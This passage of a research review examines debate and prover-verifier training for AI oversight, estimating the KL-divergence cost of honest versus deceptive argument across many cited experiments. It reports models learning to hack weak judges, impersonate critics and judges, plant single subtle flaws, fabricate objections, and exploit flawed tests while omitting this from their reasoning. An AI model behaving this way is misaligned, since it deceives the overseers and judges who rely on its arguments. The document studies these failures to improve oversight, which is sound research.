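The target of 0.15 is much more restrictive if it covers a whole response than if it is an average per token. Over a whole response, 0.15 nats would allow a strategy with a prior of 5% to reach at most about 21%. As a per-token average, it would total 7.5 nats over 50 tokens, more than twice the KL needed to go from using the strategy 5% of the time to always using it.

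The most useful result for this question is a regression by Hollinsworth and colleagues, which used two quantities to predict how often the final model deceived without detection. The quantities were how strongly the reward model preferred uncaught lies to honest answers and how often the reference policy already told such lies. Higher values of each predicted more deception in all fourteen groups of experiments. In twelve of the groups, neither quantity clearly mattered more than the other.

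The formula for a KL-penalised policy combines the same two factors. The regression used rates where the formula has log-odds, and it compared runs that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't test the formula closely, but it is direct evidence that the starting rate of deception matters after training. It also helps explain the trend with size. The larger reward models often captured the labeller's preference for uncaught lies better, but the larger reference policies told fewer of them.

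Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the setting as somewhat contrived, because anyone who reads the background facts can spot the lie. The judge in a debate on a hard problem has no such facts to check the arguments against.

A KL penalty doesn't always make a model more candid, either. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on coding problems whose tests had flaws, and told the models not to exploit them. The models learned to exploit them with or without a KL penalty, but those trained with one were more likely to leave the exploit out of their written reasoning. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of such omissions. An ordinary-looking explanation followed by an exploit may require less divergence than an explanation that admits to the exploit.

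### Debates with the best of several arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used best-of-n and rounds of self-criticism to make debaters more persuasive without training them. They found that this helped debaters more when they argued for the correct answer. With the most persuasive models, human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%. When a single adviser argued one side, the figures were 78% and 54%.

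This result comes unusually close to comparing honest and deceptive argument at the same KL divergence. If both debaters choose from the same number of draws, the same upper bound on divergence applies to each, and the honest side seems to gain more from the selection. But each debater was assigned an answer, so the comparison measures how much selection helps each side once it has its instructions, not which side a debater without an assigned answer would tend to take.

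In its 2026 experiments, the research group Arcadia Alignment let the proposer find its own answer. The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A computer can check answers to all of these questions, so the researchers could see whether a proposer that won more often was also right more often.

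For each question they drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 in model calls. The judge read each exchange and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and its probability of "yes" served as the score. With the whole collection scored, the effect of best-of-n follows from arithmetic. If the $N$ solutions are ranked from worst to best, best-of-n selects the one with rank $k$ with probability

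$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $k$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, each starts with a probability of 2%. The top solution's probability rises to 18% at $n = 10$ and to 33% at $n = 20$. The proposer's KL divergence is at most 1.4 nats at $n = 10$ and 2.0 nats at $n = 20$, by the usual upper bound for best-of-n.

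### When winning more meant being right less

Without a critic, optimising the proposer raised its win rate on the programming problems but lowered its accuracy, so a divergence of 2 nats was enough to exploit the judge's blind spots. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the judge's verdicts were a good guide to correctness there.

The prompt contained instructions to solve the problem and nothing about misleading anyone. The wrong programs that won were presumably honest mistakes that happened to convince the judge, and selection made them more common.

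Sonnet also produced correct solutions fairly often. The researchers kept only questions that it solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, which means one to four successes. At those rates, always being correct has a KL cost of 0.7 to 2.1 nats. Since both correct answers and convincing mistakes were already common, the judge's ranking probably mattered more than the difference in their KL costs.

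Adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. The critic came from the same model as the proposer, with a prompt that forbade it to concede. A rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and visual puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. This may be partly because the rebuttal prompt also forbade concessions, so a proposer with a faulty proof had to defend it.

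The extra rounds also add text, which might help by itself, so the researchers gave proposers without a critic enough thinking tokens to match the longest debates. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

### Why a stronger critic made so little difference

The researchers also optimised the critic by choosing the one of ten critiques that gave the proposer the lowest win rate. On average, this made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three domains. The result is inconclusive because heavy selection from a limited pool leaves only a few critiques to average over, which makes the estimates noisy.

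The results behind this average also varied between questions. Choosing a stronger critique helped on five of the ten programming problems, because some critiques worked out an input on which the program fails and others didn't. It did harm on another problem, where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, so selecting for a low win rate favoured critiques that merely sounded damaging.

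In one of the published examples, the judge reached the correct verdict but was persuaded by a wrong calculation. The program has to calculate how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with several equal arms, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula that fits the one sample given. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6, but the true answer is 5 (one step to reach the first end, then four on average to reach the other), so this input is a counterexample. The weaker critique miscalculated the answer as 6, concluded that the formula happened to match, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The stronger critique put the answer at 4, which is also wrong, and the proposer's chance fell to zero.

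Critics were also handicapped because the researchers turned off the debater's hidden reasoning to save money, so a critic often had to think aloud. It might announce several flaws, realise they weren't flaws, and find a real one only after the judge had reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could reason in private might gain more from optimisation.

In a follow-up comment on the post, averaging over several ordinary critiques improved results considerably. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. If ordinary critiques are already informative, developers can gain a good deal by sampling more of them, without the critic diverging from its reference policy at all. But in the earlier game between a proposer and a critic, only 1% of the critic's initial critiques were precise refutations.

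But best-of-10 can make a kind of critique at most ten times as common. A refutation with a prior of 1 in 1,000 would still appear in at most 1% of the selected critiques. So the null result doesn't show whether a trained critic that had learned such refutations would help. Arcadia suggests looking at harder questions, or at proposers under much stronger optimisation.

### The same pressure with and without an opponent

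A toy experiment with images covers a much wider range of divergence. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an agent names the class of an image, such as a particular digit, and a weak judge sees only 4 of its 36 cells. The agent chooses cells to support its claim, working alone as a consultant or taking turns with an opponent. A quantilizer controls how hard each player optimises by ranking the available choices and picking one at random from the best fraction $f$. If all choices start out equally likely, the divergence of that pick is exactly $\log(1/f)$.

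There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so a consultant that always shows the best set has a KL divergence of 11.0 nats from one that chooses at random. With a fixed judge, the consultant named the true class less often as the pressure increased, and its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between the weakest and strongest settings, depending on the dataset. In debate, accuracy at the strongest setting ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above its level with random choices.

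So the opponent prevented most of the damage but added little else. Debate never beat the random-choice baseline by more than 2.9 points at any matched strength. When the experimenters trained the judges on the games they would see, debate did about as well as consultancy. They think the opponent mainly stops the agent from finding the rare sets of cells that fool an untrained judge.

Random evidence happens to favour the true class in these images. As in the lie-detector study, staying near the reference policy was safe because the reference policy was mostly honest. The experimenters doubt that this would hold for harder tasks, because random lines from a book, for example, would seldom help anyone answer a question about it.

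### Which strategies each design can reach

The three main designs cover different parts of the problem.

| Experiment | Limit on divergence | Alternatives open to the model | Honest or correct behaviour at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 10 or 20 nats per episode | Silence or ordinary conversation | Not applicable |
| Cundy and Gleave | Depends on β | True or false answers to factual questions | Most answers |
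| Arcadia Alignment | At most 2.0 nats for the proposer | Correct solutions or convincing mistakes | One to four of eight attempts |

Only the silent teacher had to adopt behaviour that was probably very rare in the reference policy, and that behaviour was simple. In the other two experiments, honest or correct answers were common from the start. None of the three experiments gave a model the running example's choice between a rigorous argument it seldom produces and a false one it produces more often.

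The optimisation method matters as well as the divergence. Best-of-20 can raise any response's probability at most twentyfold. A trained policy has no such cap, so with the same divergence it can concentrate on a single rare strategy. The table compares the largest share a strategy could reach in each case, assuming the judge always ranks that strategy above everything else.

| Prior probability | Best-of-20 | Any policy within 2.0 nats |
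|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 59% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 39% |

For strategies that already appear in one response in twenty, best-of-20 gives a fair idea of what training would do under the same KL budget. For a strategy with a prior of 1 in 1,000, best-of-20 would show almost no change, while a trained debater could use the strategy in more than a third of its arguments. This is equally true of rigorous proofs and artful deception. Best-of-n experiments can't show whether training would find the strategy.

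## Experiments that train debaters and provers by reinforcement learning

Full training runs show which argument strategies reinforcement learning finds, but they are much less informative about KL divergence. In most published runs with debaters or provers, the KL penalty was weak or not reported, and only one team plotted how far its model moved from its starting point.

### Debate on problems the judge can't reliably solve

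Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone solves about 66% of their competition-style problems. The model in training starts slightly below that level but soon surpasses the judge, much as a lab's next model would surpass the older model supervising it.

They trained Alice, who solves the problems, with three kinds of reward. In the baseline, the judge read only her solution. In the debate version, the judge also read Bob's critique. The third version replaced the judge with a program that checks the final answer, which gives a rough ceiling on how well Alice could do.

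| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. The gain of two percentage points is small and less certain than the published probability of 99.9%. The researchers acknowledge that their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

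The debate and the baseline differed more after the peak than at it. In the baseline, Alice's accuracy soon fell while her reward kept rising, whereas in the debate her accuracy stayed near its peak. The judge's reliability, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth), declined steadily in the baseline but held up much longer in the debate. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop a run, so staying near the peak matters more to them than reaching a slightly higher one.

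### A false argument that won

One solution from late in the baseline run closely resembles the plausible false argument in the running example. A secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice notes that any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possible piles. She then assumes that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, and the judge accepts her answer of 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. A pile of $k$ letters therefore allows $k + 2$ orders rather than one, and the correct total is 704.

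The mathematical error takes up one sentence, and most of the reasoning around it is sound. Alice's solution also includes remarks she invented for Bob and the judge. Bob, who had no part in the baseline, says he couldn't find any flaws, and the judge praises her logic. Kenton and colleagues found such impersonation in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

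Impersonation was presumably very rare at the start. If it appeared in one initial solution in a thousand, raising it to 90% required a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats. If it appeared in one in a million, the minimum was 12.1 nats. The actual divergence for impersonation, the most successful deception in the run, is unknown because the paper reports neither the starting rate nor a KL divergence, and its description of the proprietary training algorithm mentions no KL limit.

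### Whether the critic only slowed Alice down

Alice didn't pick up these habits in the debate, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob's scrutiny is the obvious explanation, but she may also have learned more slowly. The team used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. If these changes made her learn eight times more slowly, the whole debate run would correspond to the first eighth of the baseline run, when impersonation may still have been uncommon.

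Some results count against this explanation. Debate reached a higher peak than the baseline, and its accuracy had levelled off by about 40% of the way through the run. Accuracy also collapsed in preliminary debates without a word limit for Bob. If those runs used a similar learning rate, debate training could move Alice far enough to lower accuracy.

Plotting accuracy against KL divergence instead of training steps would largely settle whether slower learning explains the difference in accuracy. If the debate-trained Alice is more accurate than the baseline Alice at the same KL divergence from the starting model, slower learning can't be the reason.

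### How the critic learned to win

Without word limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The team got its good results only when it limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, though Bob could reason privately at any length. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that even the limited critiques contained a lot of bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The paper concludes that debaters will hack the judge by default unless the designers restrict them.

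Some of Bob's critiques were what the designers wanted. In one problem, Alice had to minimise an expression, and her answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. Bob pointed out, in well under 100 words, that the equation has only one real root at the value she had chosen. The judge correctly ruled against her.

Bob's prompt made no lasting difference to his behaviour. One version called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. His reward rose with the number of votes Alice lost, and he ended up nitpicking in the same way under both prompts. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did.

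Length and emphasis also help the critic persuade this judge to reject correct solutions, so the earlier warning about giving the critic a weaker KL penalty than the proposer applies here. A word limit keeps the critic from exploiting length without restraining it in general, but also rules out the longer explanations that may be needed to show subtle errors.

Bob also had trouble using what he knew to persuade the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob using the correct answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too noisy, or too unresponsive to Bob's critiques, to give him a strong reward signal. Persuasive true critiques may also have been rare in Bob's starting policy, in which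 case their KL cost would be high, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Rising accuracy with a dishonest critic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic, also on competition mathematics and with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It harshly criticized every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the version with a rebuttal, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

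Differences between the two set-ups could explain this. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, so the team restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens a turn to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic that earns reward only for rejections has few real errors to find, and it has to mislead the judge to earn reward on the rest. Alice still got about a quarter of her problems wrong at her peak, so Bob could earn a reasonable amount of reward by being right. Bob was also limited to 150 words, which left him much less room for rhetoric.

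The proposer was able to improve while the verdicts got worse because training compares each solution with other solutions to the same problem, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Suppose a correct solution at first wins 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. If the critic's rhetoric later cuts these rates to 10% and 1%, the correct solution still wins more often.

A KL penalty would change the outcome. At β = 0.1, the first gap multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 55 and the second by 2.5. At β = 0.01, the second gap multiplies them by about 8,000. A dishonest critic may therefore do little harm to a proposer trained with a weak penalty but a lot to one trained with a strong penalty, which would mostly stay close to its reference policy. The Qwen team reported no KL divergence, so its result doesn't show which case applied.

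### How much help a weak judge needs

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their own judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve a problem independently. The baseline failed quickly. Adding a critique helped, and following the critique with a rebuttal from Alice helped more, bringing accuracy almost up to that of the ordinary judge with a critique alone.

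The arguments were poor. Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice replied with accusations in bold type and capitals. Even so, her first-turn solutions improved, and developers would deploy only those. This is somewhat reassuring for people who care only about the answers, but it only weakly supports the hope that both debaters will end up arguing honestly.

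Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose between two of Alice's solutions, Alice learned to hack it faster than in the baseline, because its choice depended on more than correctness. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. This shows that a layout that makes errors easier to spot isn't enough. It did not test rewarding each sound step separately, because the judge still gave a single verdict on the answer.

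Critics that received no training did no better than the baseline. Training the critic therefore seems to matter more than selecting critiques did in the best-of-n experiments, perhaps because a trained critic can keep adapting to the proposer.

### Starting from instructions to deceive

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues started training with a deceptive prompt. It told Alice to solve each problem in her hidden reasoning, plan a single subtle error, and then present a wrong answer as if it were right. Her accuracy began much lower than with the ordinary prompt, but training raised it to about the same peak, both with and without a critic. By the end she was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems.

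This is the most direct evidence so far that training can reach honest argument from a reference policy that favours deception. But the test probably wasn't very demanding, because Alice's early attempts at deception were clumsy. She gave answers that her own working didn't support, and she sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong, so honest solutions had a large advantage in reward.

Their KL cost may have been modest as well. The prompt asked Alice to find the right answer before spoiling it, so she only had to leave out the last step to be honest. If she initially did so in 1% of her responses, doing it every time would require 4.6 nats. A debater that can't solve the problem has no correct answer to give.

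Alice's recovery from the bad start didn't prevent later reward hacking. With the weakened judge and no critic, she spent about 20% of the run learning to disregard the instruction, then learned to hack the judge, though more slowly than usual. When the team prompted Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he invented errors in Alice's work throughout training, because the judge kept accepting them. Both players moved towards what the judge rewarded, which was correctness for Alice and fabrication for Bob.

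An instruction in a prompt may also be easier to unlearn than a trained habit. When Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained the bad behaviour into the model beforehand, debate training still recovered accuracy, but more slowly with weak judges or long debates.

### Tricks that work on every problem

Kenton and colleagues repeated some runs on a fifth of the training problems. With the answer checker, Alice improved faster on the training problems but did worse on new ones. With the judge, using fewer problems widened the gap in reward between training and new problems much less. They infer that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics. This may be because a judge has the same blind spots on every question, while many mathematical ideas help with only a few.

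Whether the same strategy works across problems affects how easily training finds it, even when the KL cost is the same. Suppose a run covers 1,000 problems, and the pretrained model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per response of using a trick that fools the judge on all of them. Reinforcing the trick on one problem can make it more common on the others, so finding it takes about 10,000 responses in total. If each problem instead needs a rigorous solution with its own key idea, also with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, finding all the ideas takes about 10 million responses. In both cases, the KL cost of always using the strategy is 9.2 nats per response.

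Honest argument isn't always at this disadvantage, because some careful habits, such as checking boundary cases, also carry over from one problem to the next. But a debater can flatter the judge in the same way on any problem, while the hardest part of a rigorous argument is often specific to the problem.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) reports a related failure in an experiment that did not use debate. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The models became better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks.

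Researchers who later examined the code found that, in the story task, the training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which judged the answers, didn't see the story at all. The model being trained could therefore guess an answer and invent evidence for it, but it usually couldn't construct an honest argument for the right one.

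When the critics supplied full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked for the reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original result.

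Wen and colleagues replied that they used the flawed reward deliberately, because real evaluators often lack time to read a long source. They added that many training frameworks shorten their inputs. The critics repeated only one of the experiments and did not rerun the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead. However, the story experiment is of little use for comparing KL costs, because often no honest argument for the right answer was available at any divergence.

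### Learned and theoretical equilibria

Debate theory describes what happens at equilibrium, so it matters whether training reaches one. Kenton and colleagues checked by having Alice and Bob each play against earlier and later versions of the other. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through the run, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and they showed no clear sign of the cycling that can occur in the simple proposer-critic game. They may have reached something like an equilibrium, though probably a local one, because Bob never learned to rely on good mathematics alone.

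In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models in the prover-estimator protocol, where the estimator assigns a probability to each of the prover's smaller claims. Both models started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and debated questions about long passages of text. Stronger models checked the final small claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round of debates to make its probabilities more accurate. They trained the prover after every fifth round, using GRPO with a KL penalty towards its starting model.

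Only this study tracked the divergence during debate training, and it stayed almost flat. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not clearly do better. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about one half.

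Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not produce strategies that gradient-based training can learn, and they call this failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their data make the structural claim hard to establish, because a run of 100 rounds gives the prover only about 20 updates. A run that barely changes the model can't show whether the equilibrium is worth reaching. For example, a model that stays within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from its reference policy can raise a strategy from 1% of its responses to at most about 3%.

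This result fits the earlier argument that training may not find a strategy even when it is within the KL budget. The small prover seldom broke a claim into relevant parts, so training had few good examples to reinforce. The paper's proposed next steps, which are consistent with this reading, include collecting coherent decompositions before reinforcement learning starts and training the estimator separately first.

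### What judges reward

An honest argument may be easy to reach and still lose in training if the judge doesn't favour it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured how often judges sided with the truth after hearing a debate, though it involved no training. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three 100-word turns.

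The study emphasises how much debate changed the judges' accuracy. In training, their accuracy after the debate matters more, because the verdict determines the reward. If a debater could choose its side, and every debate had the average win rate, the gap in win rate between the two sides would multiply the odds of choosing the true side by the factors in the last column.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate | Effect on the odds of the true side at β = 0.1 |
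|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | × 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | × 3,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | × 330 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | × 0.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 became somewhat less accurate after the debates, though the change wasn't statistically significant. It would still have rewarded the truth far more strongly than people did. One reason is that it often had the right answer beforehand, whereas the researchers chose human participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. When the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4 with true and false beliefs equally often, its accuracy after debate was 50.8%, which would give the truth almost no advantage.

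How much reward honest argument gets depends heavily on what the judge already believes, and debate corrects false beliefs only in some judges. When the prompt gave the judge a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate outperformed a single adviser only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

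Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, combining people's votes according to their confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but voting didn't significantly improve language models' accuracy. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge who alone was right switched to the majority's view 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong did so 17.7% of the time. With three different models, the pattern reversed. The difference among identical models wasn't statistically significant after controlling for the judges' confidence, and the false beliefs came from prompts, so this is only weak evidence that falsehood persuades better.

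An older paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that training debaters made the judge more accurate, whereas earlier attempts had found no significant improvement. According to Kenton and colleagues, the experimenters used DPO and gave each debater the wrong answer to defend half the time. The debaters could therefore get better or worse at arguing a given side, but they couldn't learn to prefer the honest one.

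### Provers that help and provers that deceive

Kirchner and colleagues restarted their helpful and sneaky provers from the same weights in every round and changed only the verifier's training data, so the rounds are unusually easy to compare. We can roughly measure how hard each round's verifier is to deceive from those weights by counting the steps the sneaky prover needs before its wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.

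The number generally rose from round to round. To check that this wasn't a side effect of one model playing both roles, the team also trained provers that played only the sneaky role. Some of these attacks succeeded until the fourth round against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but none succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one against a verifier ten times larger.

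A better verifier passes fewer of the starting model's wrong solutions, so successful deception is rarer in that model. If the share that pass falls from 10% to 0.1%, the KL cost of always producing one that passes rises from 2.3 to 6.9 nats. The number of training steps doesn't establish how much the cost rose, because it also depends on how often the prover samples a successful deception and how much more reward that deception earns. The team used ChatGPT's default KL coefficient but did not publish its value or the KL divergence.

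The sneaky prover's early wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes. It later learned to keep nearly everything sound and put the flaw in one place, such as an equation that mistranslates a sentence of the problem. When GPT-4 graded these later solutions piece by piece, the average score was higher than before, but the worst piece still scored very low. This supports the theoretical suggestion that a false argument may need only one unusual step.

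The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people with 45 seconds per solution could check its work about as well as the starting model's. A model trained only for correctness was even more accurate, but its solutions became almost unreadable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. The difference is the "legibility tax", the accuracy lost in making solutions easy to check.

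Kirchner and colleagues got their best results with a reward that prioritised convincing the verifier over playing the assigned role. When they reversed the priority, the sneaky prover got faster, not slower, at finding exploits between the first and third rounds. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style rather than the error. If so, a deceptive strategy can be easy to spot in training for reasons unrelated to its falsehood.

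They also tried a base model without the light mathematical fine-tuning, and training went qualitatively the same way, which suggests that moderate changes in the prior didn't matter much here. But these were grade-school problems, which the model could often solve from the start.

### Separating the solution from its presentation

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* describes a way to avoid the legibility tax. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A separate translator then rewrites the solution for a small verifier without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator tries to get the verifier to accept wrong answers.

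| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on held-out problems, and its solutions tended to become shorter and better structured. The sneaky version took longer to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first. The paper did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. It acknowledges that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

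For honest argument, the design suggests that finding the answer and explaining it clearly may be separate skills with separate KL costs. A debater that must learn both at once needs responses that are correct and clear, which may be much rarer than responses with just one of these properties. If each property has a prior probability of 1% and the two are independent, getting both every time requires 9.2 nats. Splitting the work between two models doesn't reduce the total, but each model needs only 4.6 nats and has to find a 1-in-100 strategy instead of a 1-in-10,000 one.

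The experimenters set β, the KL penalty coefficient, to 0.001 for both the solver and the translator. If the penalty applies to the divergence of the whole response, one extra point of reward would offset 1,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty can hardly have limited which strategies the models could learn. They didn't report how far training moved the models.

### Estimating KL costs from training runs

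The table lists what each team disclosed about KL divergence.

| Experiment | KL penalty | Divergence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | None mentioned | No |
| Concurrent Qwen3 debates | None mentioned | No |
| Guan and Hou | Yes, strength not given | Yes, almost flat |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Small, coefficient not given | No |
| *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* | 0.001 | No |

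Accuracy is a poor substitute for the missing KL figures. If Alice started at about 65%, reaching 74.7% could have required as little as 0.02 nats, provided every problem improved by the same amount. If the gain came from a tenth of the problems, which she went from solving once in a thousand attempts to always solving, it would have required 6.9 nats on each of those and 0.7 nats averaged over all problems. Both cases fit the same accuracy curve, but only in the second would training have found rare honest arguments.

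The order in which strategies appear is slightly more informative. In the baseline, accuracy rose before reward hacking took over, which suggests that correct solutions were closer to the starting model than the most effective tricks. This is unsurprising, since Alice solved nearly two thirds of the problems from the start. We can't infer from it whether correct solutions or tricks would appear first on problems she almost never solves.

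Teams could record the KL divergence with little extra work by estimating it at each checkpoint from responses they have already sampled, separately for the proposer and the critic. Hidden reasoning needs its own estimate because it adds to the total even though the judge never reads it, and a long stretch of it could obscure a small but important change in the visible argument.

They would also need to know how common each strategy was before training. For impersonation, a text search through a few hundred thousand responses from Alice's starting model might be enough. Identifying rigorous solutions and precise refutations would require expert graders, as in the study of starting models proposed earlier. If they also kept the training samples, they could see when each strategy first appeared, and whether a strategy that never became common was absent from the samples or present but poorly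 rewarded.

The most informative experiment would repeat the same debate under several KL limits, say 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats, on problems that the starting model rarely solves. Each run would need enough samples to find both rigorous arguments and convincing false ones, or a few examples of each to start from. If false arguments dominated at 5 nats and rigorous ones only at 10, deceptive argument would be easier to reach than honest argument for that model and judge. Repeating the runs without a critic would show how much of the difference a critic removes.
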